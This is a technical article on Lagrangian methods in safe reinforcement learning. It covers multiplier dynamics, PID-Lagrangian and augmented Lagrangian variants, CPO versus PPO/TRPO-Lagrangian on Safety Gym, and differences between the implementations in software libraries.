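| 125 | 100 | 3.5 | 0.035 |

After the update at a cost of 50, cost would have 47% of the weight in the combined advantage under the plain rule and 3.5% under Adam. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody would choose a learning rate of 0.035 for the plain rule in a task with such costs. More importantly, Adam's early response does not depend on the size of the violation.

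If the cost stays at 50, λ reaches 1 after 29 updates. With batches of 20,000 steps, the agent completes 580 episodes in that time, with a total cost 14,500 above what the limit allows. λ would rise at the same rate if the cost were 500.

Later in training, Adam's step does depend on the size of the excess, but only relative to past excesses. Its squared-gradient average has a long enough memory to cover a run of 500 updates, so each step is in effect 0.035 times the recent excess, divided by the typical size of the excess over the run so far. If an agent exceeds its limit by 100 for 50 updates and then by 5 for another 150, its steps shrink to about 0.0036, a tenth of what an excess of 5 would have produced at the start.

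Adam's average of recent gradients also delays recovery. Suppose the cost is 50 for 60 updates, which brings λ to 2.1, and then drops to 15. The plain rule would lower λ at once, but with Adam λ rises for another 11 updates, to about 2.25, because the old violations still dominate the average. It then falls about half as fast as it rose. The agent is over-penalized throughout and gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. Costs in a real run change less abruptly, so the delay will usually be less visible.

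### A cycle with two policies

Even without noise or Adam, the update can cycle forever. For the delivery robot from the beginning, the fast policy scores higher when λ is below 0.25, and the safe one when λ is above it. Let η be 0.001 and the limit 25, and let the robot always adopt the policy with the higher score:

| Iteration | λ | Policy | Cost | Return | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
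| 1 | 0.24 | fast | 85 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | safe | 5 | 10 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.28 | safe | 5 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.26 | safe | 5 | 10 | 0.24 |

The fifth iteration repeats the first. Because λ returns to its starting value, the excesses over the limit sum to zero across the cycle, and the average cost is exactly 25. The average return is 15, the same as that of the best mixture within the limit, but no policy in the sequence is that mixture. If training stops at an arbitrary iteration, there is a one-in-four chance that the final policy has a cost of 85.

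A smaller learning rate doesn't help. With η = 0.0001 and λ starting at 0.249, λ moves only between 0.249 and 0.255, and the costs are still 85, 5, 5 and 5. A better formula for λ wouldn't help either, because this robot's best response is always one of the two pure policies. A neural network that changes gradually can in principle settle on the mixture, but it has a different problem.

### Lag and overshoot

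Now suppose a policy changes gradually, with each update changing its episodic cost by 10 × (0.25 − λ). The cost stays constant at λ = 0.25 and falls by 1 per update at λ = 0.35. Let η be 0.001 and the cost limit 25, with a starting cost of 45 and a starting λ of 0.25.

λ rises while the cost is above the limit of 25. It peaks at about 0.45 after 16 updates, just as the cost reaches the limit. With the penalty at its strongest, the cost is falling by 2 per update, so it overshoots the limit and reaches a minimum near 5. By then λ is back down to 0.25 and still falling, and the cost starts to rise again. One cycle takes about 63 updates, and the oscillations never shrink in this simple model.

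In the model, the program updates λ before it updates the policy. If the order is reversed, each policy update uses a λ that is one batch old, and the swings grow by about 37% per cycle.

Stooke and colleagues found this pattern in their own training runs. On DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons, cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They explain it with an analysis that John Platt and Alan Barr published in 1988. When the parameters x follow the gradient of an objective f plus λ times a constraint g, and λ grows at the rate αg, the combined motion is:

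ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a spring with friction. The multiplier's learning rate α sets the stiffness, and the curvature of the objective and the constraint supplies the friction A. Platt and Barr showed that the motion converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning that there is friction in every direction. They also noted that it tends to oscillate on the way. The objective of a neural network policy is not convex, so friction is not guaranteed in reinforcement learning, and the gradual policy above has none.

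### PID-Lagrangian

Stooke and colleagues treat the problem as one of control engineering, in which λ is the control input and d is the level to maintain. Seen this way, the usual update is an integral controller, since λ is η times the sum of all past excesses. It still responds to old violations after the cost has changed. Their PID-Lagrangian method (2020) adds a proportional term and a derivative term:

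```
Δ ← J_C − d
∂ ← max(0, J_C − previous J_C)
I ← max(0, I + Δ)
λ ← max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)
```

With K_P = K_D = 0 this is the traditional rule, and K_I takes the place of η.

The proportional term responds to the current excess cost and disappears with it. With K_P = 0.01, K_I = 0.001, K_D = 0.01, a limit of 25 and a stored sum I of 300, a rise in cost from 45 to 50 gives proportional, integral and derivative terms of 0.25, 0.325 and 0.05, so λ is 0.625. If the next batch has a cost of 20, the terms are −0.05, 0.32 and 0, and λ drops to 0.27. With the integral term alone, λ would have dropped only from 0.325 to 0.32.

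In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength β adds β∇g∇gᵀ to the friction. This matrix is positive semidefinite, so adding it never reduces the friction. For the gradual policy above, K_P = 0.01 shrinks the swings by about 5% per update, leaving about 2% of the original swing after one full cycle.

The integral term is still necessary because, with a proportional term alone, λ is positive only while the agent violates the limit. With K_P = 0.01, keeping λ at 0.25 would require the measured cost to stay 25 above the limit.

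The derivative term adds to λ when cost rises, even if the agent is still within its limit. For example, a rise in cost from 10 to 20 adds 10 × K_D. The term is zero when cost falls, so it does not slow an agent that is becoming safer. Differences between noisy measurements are even noisier, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages and calculated the derivative over 15 iterations.

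### Its results on Safety Gym

The 2020 experiments used PPO with a recurrent network on four Safety Gym tasks. The cost limits were 25 for PointGoal1, 50 for CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2, and mostly 200 for DoggoButton1. Each batch had 13,312 steps, so each estimate of J_C came from only about 13 finished episodes.

On DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.01, the traditional rule oscillated at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and a proportional gain (K_P) of 1 damped the oscillations. On DoggoGoal2, Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. With the traditional rule, raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also lowered the return. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations shrank to the noise level for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high up to about 0.1.

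They measured violations by summing only the positive excesses over training. This is the right choice for oscillating runs, because excesses and shortfalls cancel in the average cost. In the two-policy cycle, the average excess is zero, but the positive excesses total 60 every four iterations. With four runs per setting, the proportional term reduced violations on all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

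A further test on DoggoButton1 shows why a fast integral controller lowers reward. With K_I = 0.1, the weight on cost, λ/(1+λ), jumped between its extremes during the first 500 iterations. Cost no longer oscillated, but the agent earned less reward in the long run. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the return was high, presumably because the agent could learn about the task in every iteration instead of alternating between ignoring cost and ignoring reward.

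Adding the derivative term removed the overshoot on the same task. In two other runs, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. The derivative term made the cost rise more slowly towards the new limit, which would give a human supervisor time to intervene.

Stooke and colleagues presented their results as a new state of the art, improving on the benchmarks of Ray and colleagues. The evidence for damping is good, because both update rules ran on the same network and across a wide range of K_I. The comparison with the older benchmarks is less controlled, since Ray and colleagues used plain feedforward networks and a cost limit of 25 on every task. Stooke and colleagues also tuned the gains by hand and list a cost scaling of 1/10, so their values may not suit a program that uses raw costs. Their baseline updated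 the multiplier with plain gradient steps, so it lacked the additional delay that Adam's averaging causes.

Some implementations now update the multiplier with PID control but keep the original algorithm's name. FSRL describes its PPO-Lagrangian agent as PPO with a PID Lagrangian, so its results can differ from SafePO's because of the multiplier rule alone.

### Augmented Lagrangians

An older remedy for oscillation changes the policy's objective instead of the rule for λ. The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on the excess:

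J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (β/2)·max(0, J_C − d)²

When cost exceeds the limit, the slope of this objective with respect to cost is −(λ + β(J_C − d)), so the policy acts as if the multiplier were λ plus β times the excess, much as with a proportional term. Stooke and colleagues compared the two in the spring equation and found that the quadratic penalty adds the same friction as the proportional term, but also adds a term that depends on the curvature of the constraint and can counteract that friction.

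The penalty factor β can also serve as the learning rate η for λ. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the multiplier update by comparing the optimality conditions of the original and augmented problems. They match if the new multiplier equals the effective one, λ plus β times the violation, which is the ordinary update with η = β. The paper applies this update to a separate multiplier for every state. Because there are infinitely many states, a neural network has to learn the multipliers by regression.

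*PPO-EAL*, from June 2026, applies an augmented Lagrangian to PPO. Jiatao Ding and colleagues prove that the augmented problem has the same solutions locally as the original if β is finite but large enough and the multipliers are near their optimal values. In the experiments, they set β equal to the multiplier's learning rate. When they made β 50 and 100 times larger, a four-legged robot broke some of the safety limits. They suggest that a large penalty dominates the policy gradient and amplifies noise.

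The paper's policy loss also differs from the theory. It squares PPO's clipped cost term, which contains neither the measured cost nor the limit. Because the cost advantages are normalized, this term starts each policy update near zero. The penalty therefore acts only if the update would raise the predicted cost. If the code follows the printed formula, λ alone has to correct an existing violation.

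A second version of the algorithm adds a term that Ding and colleagues call momentum. Each update changes λ by the usual amount plus a gain k_d times the latest change in cost. This term is the proportional term of PID-Lagrangian in another form, although they describe it as a derivative-type correction. Over many updates, the changes in cost add up to the current cost minus the first one, so λ contains k_d times the current cost (apart from the effect of the floor at zero).

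The paper compares average rewards over the last 100 training iterations:

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-EAL | PPO-EAL with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing one pole on a cart | 596.37 | 597.43 | 597.22 | 597.68 |
| Balancing two linked poles | 577.26 | 575.26 | 576.30 | 577.28 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 18.47 | 18.66 | 35.38 | 33.69 |
| Walking on four legs | 27.19 | 27.07 | 27.54 | 27.59 |

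According to the paper, PPO-Lagrangian met the safety limits in all four tasks, and its reward was within 2% of the momentum version's in three of them. The large reward gap in the fourth, the robot arm task, is weak evidence about multiplier updates, because plain PPO, which has no multiplier, did just as badly there.

Ding and colleagues repeated the walking task with five random seeds. Without momentum, one seed clearly met all three limits, and the table's PPO-EAL result for walking comes from that seed. With momentum, two seeds clearly met the limits, and the average torque violation fell from 8.4 to 4.2 per 100,000 steps, against a limit of 5. This drop supports the case for a proportional term. The seed test left out PPO-Lagrangian, so it does not show whether PPO-EAL or PPO-Lagrangian is more reliable. A gear-assembly test on a real robot compared PPO-EAL only with plain PPO. PPO-EAL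 succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, against 30% for PPO.

### Other signals and controllers

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also treats training as a control problem but replaces the PID controller with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything unknown about the system, including the drift caused by the changing policy, as one disturbance. An observer estimates this disturbance from the measured costs, and the multiplier compensates for it while the cost follows a smooth reference path to the limit. The paper claims that this regulates the cost faster and more stably than the classical and PID updates.

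*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* adds a visual danger score to the multiplier update. A model that compares images with text produces the score by measuring how closely the robot's view matches a description of danger. The update adds η₂ × (mean score − τ), where τ is a reference level, to the usual excess J_C − d, and Adam uses the sum to update the multiplier. The multiplier can therefore rise on a dangerous-looking batch even if the measured cost is within the limit d.

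This changes the limit that the agent trains towards. The multiplier settles when the sum is zero, so the cost settles at d only if the mean score equals τ. With η₂ = 50 and a nominal limit of 25, the agent would settle at a cost of 20 if the mean score stayed 0.1 above τ, and at 30 if it stayed 0.1 below.

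## The Safety Gym experiments of 2019

The names PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian date from November 2019, when Ray and colleagues combined PPO and TRPO with a learned multiplier and tested them on Safety Gym, a new set of simulated robot tasks. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) had outperformed an algorithm almost identical to TRPO-Lagrangian in the paper that introduced CPO two years earlier, but TRPO-Lagrangian did better than CPO on Safety Gym.

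### How CPO sets its penalty

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted every policy during training to stay near the limit, and not just the final one. CPO maximizes TRPO's reward surrogate within TRPO's bound on the KL divergence, and adds a second condition:

J_C(π_old) + E[A_c] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

The left side predicts the new policy's cost by adding a correction to the measured cost. The correction is based on the cost advantages of the actions the new policy would take. Like TRPO's surrogate, the prediction is reliable only for small changes to the policy.

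CPO then simplifies the problem as TRPO does. With Δ for the change in the policy's parameters, and g_r, g_c and F as before, it becomes:

maximize g_rᵀΔ subject to (J_C − d) + g_cᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ

The solution is a step along F⁻¹(g_r − λg_c), the same form of direction that TRPO-Lagrangian uses. However, CPO recalculates λ at every update from the current gradients and the current distance to the limit, so λ needs no starting value or learning rate. A line search then checks the predicted cost as well as the divergence.

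Take a policy with two parameters, where F is the identity matrix and the longest permitted step has length 1. Let g_r be (3, 4), g_c be (0, 10) and the limit be 25:

| Measured cost | CPO's step | Predicted change in return | Predicted new cost | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (0.6, 0.8) | +5 | 23 | 0 |
| 25 | (1, 0) | +3 | 25 | 0.4 |
| 31 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 25 | 0.625 |
| 40 | (0, −1) | −4 | 30 | – |

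At a cost of 15, the ordinary TRPO step stays within the limit. At 25, CPO removes the part of the step that would raise cost, and at 31 it gives up any increase in return so that it can get back to the limit. At 40, no permitted step reaches the limit, so CPO ignores the reward and takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. A learned multiplier with η = 0.01 would rise by 0.06 at a cost of 31.

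Achiam and colleagues also proved a bound on how far one exact CPO update can exceed the limit:

√(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound is very loose. With the paper's settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, it comes to about 5,600 times ε_C. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 200, so with a limit of 10 the bound rules out nothing once ε_C is above 0.034. The case for CPO therefore depended on its experiments.

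### The comparison of 2017

The competing method, primal-dual optimization (PDO), takes a TRPO step along F⁻¹(g_r − λg_c), then updates λ with the projected rule described above. PDO is equivalent to TRPO-Lagrangian, since dividing by 1 + λ does not change a TRPO step. PDO used the same networks, batch sizes, trust region and line search as CPO.

Achiam and colleagues used two tasks, Circle and Gather. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves a safe strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns 10 points for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it picks up. A point mass and a four-legged "ant" learned both tasks, and a simple humanoid learned only Circle. Achiam and colleagues set a cost limit between 0.1 and 10 for each combination of robot and task, and ran five random seeds for the point mass and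 ten for the other robots.

In all but one combination, the constrained cost also included the output of the failure predictor mentioned earlier, a network that estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. This warns the agent before any real cost occurs. The learning curves comparing CPO with PDO show this enlarged cost, not the original one.

CPO quickly brought the cost to the limit and held it there, almost exactly for the point mass. PDO usually satisfied the limit by the end but often over- or under-corrected before then. On Ant-Circle, PDO stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost jumped faster than λ could adjust. Achiam and colleagues concluded that CPO generally enforced constraints better without losing return.

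They also tried starting PDO's multiplier, λ, at 1,000 in the point-mass tasks. The agent then stayed within the limit but could earn much less reward. This was nearly inevitable, because λ falls so slowly from that value that it is in practice a very large fixed penalty. At η = 0.01 and Point-Circle's limit of 5, λ falls by only 0.05 per update even if the agent incurs no cost, so it would take 20,000 updates, or a billion steps of experience, to reach zero.

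The choice of learning rate was coarse as well. Achiam and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the results for 0.01, which did better. They used the same rate for limits that differed by a factor of 100. In Point-Gather, an excess of one bomb per episode would raise λ by only 0.01 per update, so the penalty for a bomb would take 1,000 updates to match the reward for an apple. A higher learning rate might have helped PDO there. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is hard to choose, and say that CPO has the advantage of not needing one.

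### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released on November 21, 2019, has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate to turn or go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must learn to walk before it can perform a task.

Each robot has three tasks. In Goal it drives to a series of target positions, in Button it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box to a series of targets. The reward is dense, meaning the robot receives some of it for progress towards the target as well as for arriving.

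The obstacles differ in how they behave:

- Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can enter freely, at a cost.
- Vases are light objects that it must not touch or move.
- Pillars are fixed and block the way.
- Gremlins move around, so the robot has to keep out of their path.
- Wrong buttons look like goals, but pressing one incurs a cost.

Level 0 of each task has no obstacles and is for debugging, level 1 has some obstacles, and level 2 has many. Three robots, three tasks and two levels with costs make 18 constrained environments. Safety Gym rearranges the layout at random before every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route.

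Safety Gym assigns each step a cost of 0 or 1 but sets no limit on the total, because Ray and colleagues think the designer should choose it. In their experiments they set the limit at d = 25 in all 18 environments, so an agent could spend an average of 2.5% of each 1,000-step episode in unsafe contact. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, which at their batch size is about 333 updates of the policy and the multiplier. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, or about 1,667 updates at its batch size.

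The five algorithms were PPO and TRPO without constraints, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. RCPO was not among them. Each algorithm ran 54 times, with three random seeds per environment.

### Three scores and a ranking rule

Returns and costs differ too much between environments for a plain average. Ray and colleagues therefore divided each result by that of unconstrained PPO in the same environment, marked here with the superscript PPO:

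- Normalized return: J_R / J_R^PPO
- Normalized violation: max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C^PPO − d)
- Normalized cost rate: ρ / ρ^PPO

J_R and J_C are the undiscounted return and cost per episode at the end of training. The cost rate ρ is the total cost of the whole training run divided by its number of steps. (A tiny constant keeps the denominator of the violation positive if PPO itself meets the limit.)

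Suppose PPO ends with a return of 20, a cost of 85 and a cost rate of 0.08. A constrained agent with a return of 8, a cost of 28 and a cost rate of 0.03 would score 0.4 for return, 3/60 = 0.05 for violation and 0.375 for cost rate.

The violation score counts only cost above the limit, so runs below the limit cannot cancel runs above it. An agent whose cost varies around the limit will have a small positive average violation even if its mean cost is exactly at the limit of 25. Ray and colleagues allow for this by requiring only that the violation be zero or within noise of zero.

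The cost rate reflects safety throughout training as well as at the end. Ray and colleagues call this choice potentially controversial, but defend it because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. They acknowledge that a wildly oscillating run can have the same rate as a steady one. The measure also fits poorly with their argument for constraints. They argue that reducing cost further below the limit brings no meaningful gain in safety, yet doing so always improves the cost rate score. A good score need not be zero. If PPO's rate is 0.1, an agent that stays exactly at the limit throughout training scores 0.25.

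The Safety Gym experiments rank every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that satisfies it. Between two satisfying agents trained for equally long, one dominates if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. Under the first rule, a robot that never moves ranks above one that does the task very well at a cost of 26, unless the excess counts as noise.

### The results

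These are the averages over all 18 environments:

| Score | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.24 | 0.331 | 0.784 | 1.094 | 1.0 |
| Violation | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.593 | 1.132 | 1.0 |
| Cost rate | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.646 | 1.004 | 1.0 |

The two Lagrangian methods removed about 98% of the excess cost. In an environment where PPO has a cost of 100, their violations of 0.026 and 0.018 correspond to costs of about 27 and 26, and CPO's 0.593 corresponds to a cost of 69. CPO therefore comes below both Lagrangian methods under the ranking rule, although it earned more than twice the reward of either. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has both a higher return and a higher cost rate than PPO-Lagrangian.

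Under the cost limit, the Lagrangian agents lost most of the reward. How much an ideal agent would have kept is unknown, because the scores are relative to an agent that ignores the limit, and the experiments did not estimate the best score possible within it. A perfect policy with a cost of 25 might score 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in another. Ray and colleagues interpreted the scores as showing a need for stronger or better-tuned algorithms. The later PID results of Stooke and colleagues also suggest that Lagrangian methods could improve on these first scores.

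The averages also hide large differences between robots:

| Robot | Score | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Return | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 | 1.436 |
| Point | Violation | 0.054 | 0.014 | 0.353 | 0.975 |
| Car | Return | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 1.158 |
| Car | Violation | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.361 | 0.909 |
| Doggo | Return | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.552 | 0.688 |
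| Doggo | Violation | 0.021 | 0.019 | 1.065 | 1.513 |

With the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian was better than PPO-Lagrangian on all three measures, including a slightly lower cost rate (0.274 against 0.278). Much of its lead in return probably comes from the underlying optimizer, since unconstrained TRPO had a 44% higher return than unconstrained PPO with this robot. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 39% of its unconstrained version's average return and PPO-Lagrangian kept 35%, a much smaller gap.

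On Doggo, the Lagrangian agents roughly satisfied the limit but made almost no progress on the tasks. Unconstrained PPO and TRPO both learned to walk and do the tasks, so the robot was not too hard to control. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms struggle to learn safe locomotion, but do not explain why. One plausible explanation, which the published scores do not test, is that a robot that has just begun to walk bumps into things before it earns much reward. The multiplier can then rise until standing still is the better choice.

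Doggo makes up a third of the overall average return, so it lowers that average considerably. Over Point and Car alone, PPO-Lagrangian's return is 0.36 and TRPO-Lagrangian's is 0.47. Obstacle density matters about as much. From level 1 to level 2, PPO-Lagrangian's return falls from 0.354 to 0.126 and TRPO-Lagrangian's from 0.509 to 0.153.

Anyone comparing a new algorithm with these figures has to use the same set of environments. Training one algorithm on all 18 with three seeds takes more than two billion steps, so Ray and colleagues recommend a smaller set of six for researchers with little computing power. This set contains four Point environments, one Car and one Doggo, and only one of the six is at level 2. The Lagrangian methods look better on these six, with returns of 0.38 and 0.565, than on all 18.

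### Why CPO missed the limit

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks previously used to test CPO. They write that the result "contradicts" the 2017 result. In its announcement, OpenAI called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO" but described the results as preliminary.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) writes that the results indicate CPO did keep its predicted cost within the limit, so he suspects the prediction was wrong. He was first author of the CPO paper and joint first author of the Safety Gym paper, so bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation for the reversal.

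The way each method sets λ suggests why prediction errors would hurt CPO more. Suppose the surrogate underestimates the new policy's cost by 4 at every update. CPO then gets a cost of 29 each time it targets 25, because it calculates λ from scratch at every update and doesn't correct for earlier errors. A learned multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above 25, whatever the cause, and this eventually brings the cost down. The same slow accumulation made PDO late to react on Ant-Circle, but it corrects a persistent bias.

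This account does not fully explain why CPO's violations were so large. To stay at a cost of 69 with a limit of 25, CPO would have to miss its target by 44 at every update, or take recovery steps that repeatedly failed to reduce the cost. Neither Ray and colleagues nor Achiam compares predicted and measured costs update by update, so the explanation is an inference, and poor settings could produce the same results.

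The 2019 runs also left out CPO's failure predictor. In the 2017 tests, the predictor almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, so leaving it out put CPO at a disadvantage. The omission is unlikely to explain the whole result, since CPO nearly met the limit without the predictor on the easier tasks of 2017. The predictor might have mattered more in Safety Gym's cluttered layouts, where an early warning is more useful.

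Another candidate is the value of λ_GAE used for the cost advantages. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues had to set it below 1 for the ant and the humanoid, and chose 0.5, because CPO otherwise greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. CPO uses this gradient to predict how much a step will change the cost. In the example with two parameters, if the true cost gradient were (0, 5) instead of (0, 10), the step taken at a cost of 31 would lower the cost to 28, not 25. Ray and colleagues do not give their value of λ_GAE for the cost advantages in their description of the experiments.

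The two papers disagree more about CPO than about Lagrangian methods. The earlier paper found that PDO usually met the limit by the end of training but violated it along the way. The Safety Gym violation scores measure the end of training, when the Lagrangian methods again met the limit well but CPO did not, which was a new finding. CPO also had a higher normalized cost rate over the whole of training, at 0.646 against 0.265 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

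Both criticisms reappear in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), which compared a new method with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, using the same networks for all. CPO broke the limit in all four tasks. The Lagrangian methods updated their multipliers slowly and unstably, which made them too cautious in a circle task with a point robot and slow to meet the limit in the ant version. The 2017 verdict still appears in applied work, however. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) cites the original paper and lists as a main advantage of CPO that it generally enforces constraints better than primal-dual optimization.

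### Seeds, tuning and a single limit

Ray and colleagues ran only three seeds per environment, and their tables of normalized scores give averages without any measure of spread. The gap in violation between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is still too consistent to dismiss as noise. Across seven sets of environments, some of them overlapping, CPO's lowest average violation is 0.353, and the highest for a Lagrangian method is 0.056. The difference in return between PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian is much less certain, and is only 0.001 with the Car robot.

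Tuning is a greater concern. Ray and colleagues hand-tuned each class of algorithm until it performed reasonably, and they warn against treating the results as the best each class can achieve. They do not say how many settings they tried for each class. The Lagrangian methods also have two settings to tune that CPO lacks, the starting value and learning rate of λ. Achiam notes that gaps in reported performance between deep learning methods often come from undisclosed differences in tuning. The scores therefore compare five particular configurations and are weaker evidence of what CPO or PPO-Lagrangian can do in general.

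All the constrained runs also used the same cost limit, d = 25, although the cost an unconstrained agent causes differs greatly between environments. The plotted costs reach about 80 in PointGoal1, which would have to fall by roughly two thirds to meet the limit, and about 300 in CarButton1, which would have to fall by more than nine tenths. A looser limit could change the order of the algorithms and the amount of reward they give up, but the 2019 experiments did not vary d.

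## Adoption in software libraries and research papers

OpenAI released code for all five algorithms along with the Safety Gym results, so other researchers could run PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian without writing them themselves. Both are also easy to add to an existing program. In OmniSafe, the PPO-Lagrangian class inherits from the PPO class and adds four short methods, which create the multiplier, log it, update it from the latest episodic cost, and combine the reward and cost advantages. A researcher with a working PPO needs little more than these methods and a cost critic.

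Developers soon had good reason to rewrite the agents. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI never updated its code after release, and that the code depends on the long-deprecated first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning framework.

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) provides 16 environments that run on PyBullet, a free physics engine, and tests five policy gradient algorithms on them as baselines for future research. The companion code, *RL Safety Algorithms*, works with any environment that has the standard Gym interface. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms with one file each, and a successor to Safety Gym. Much the same group at Peking University wrote OmniSafe. FSRL builds on Tianshou, a general reinforcement learning library.

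Safety-Gymnasium changed the tasks as well as the software. It added speed-limited running tasks and two robots, a racecar and an ant, and it altered the Point and Car robots to stop them from oscillating excessively. A PointGoal1 score from 2019 is therefore not directly comparable with one from SafePO or OmniSafe, even if both use a cost limit of 25.

### Settings that differ between versions

| Setting | OpenAI, 2019 | SafePO | OmniSafe | FSRL |
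|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation normalization | off | on | optional | – |
| Hidden layer width | 256 | 64, or 256 for Doggo and Ant | 64 | 128 |
| Batch size | 30,000 steps per update for Point and Car | minibatches of 64 (PPO) and 128 (TRPO) | 20,000 steps per update | – |
| Initial λ | set in the code | 0.001 | chosen by the user | no separate value; PID gains of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1 |
| Cost limit | 25 | 25 | 25 in its benchmark | 10 by default |

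(FSRL's agents have no default argument for the two settings marked with a dash.)

Observation normalization and layer width change what the policy and the critics can learn, while the number of steps per update affects how noisy the cost estimate J_C is. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results, also gives a setting for short runs, with batches of 2,048 steps. Such a batch contains only two full 1,000-step episodes, so the estimate is much noisier unless the program averages over earlier batches.

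The multiplier settings matter most at the start of training. Suppose an agent's cost is 50 in its first batch, against a limit of 25. With SafePO's settings, cost then gets only 3.5% of the weight in the combined advantage, as in the Adam example above. With FSRL's default gains, the proportional and integral terms alone give a λ of 1.26, so cost gets 56% of the weight.

FSRL's TRPO-Lagrangian bounds the KL divergence at 0.001 by default, a tenth of the value in the original TRPO experiments. The length of a TRPO step grows with the square root of this bound, so FSRL's steps are about a third as long. FSRL's default cost limit is also much stricter than those in the other libraries.

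### One algorithm, several scores

Ji, Zhang and colleagues compared SafePO with the older implementations on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They divided each return by that of unconstrained PPO and each cost by the limit of 25, so a normalized cost above 1 exceeds the limit. The table averages their scores over the four navigation tasks (Goal and Button, with the Point and Car robots) and the six speed-limited tasks.

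| Implementation | Navigation: return | Navigation: cost | Speed limit: return | Speed limit: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, SafePO | 0.44 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, *RL Safety Algorithms* | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.85 |

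On the speed-limited tasks, SafePO's versions get returns about 80% higher than OpenAI's. The gap is widest for the humanoid, where SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian has a return of 0.72 and OpenAI's has 0.07. OpenAI's TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO also do badly there, at 0.05 each, which suggests that the cause is code or settings that all three share, not the multiplier. The missing observation normalization is a plausible cause, since a humanoid's sensors report many quantities on different scales. OpenAI had also chosen its settings for other tasks, because Safety Gym had no speed limits.

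On the navigation tasks, which are closest to the 2019 tasks, OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian has a higher average return and a lower average cost than SafePO's. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Ji and colleagues that SafePO matches or outperforms the existing implementations. Their summary score obscures the difference. It divides average return by average cost, which gives SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian 0.64 and OpenAI's 0.41 over all ten tasks. This ratio rewards cutting cost far below the limit. An agent with a return of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5 would score 1, while an agent with a return of 0.9 and a cost of 1, exactly at the limit, would score 0.9, although the second agent solves the constrained problem better.

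CPO's costs depend on the implementation too. On the four navigation tasks, its average cost is 2.8 times the limit in OpenAI's code, 2.5 times in *RL Safety Algorithms* and 1.5 times in SafePO. FSRL's developers argue that CPO's bad reputation comes from the Safety Gym code and settings. They write that many later papers used the same implementations and so may have reported the same failures, but that CPO can satisfy the limit in most tasks with suitable settings. SafePO's results are consistent with this, since its CPO meets the limit on six of the ten tasks, compared with three for OpenAI's. However, all six are speed-limited tasks, and SafePO's CPO exceeds the limit on all four navigation tasks.

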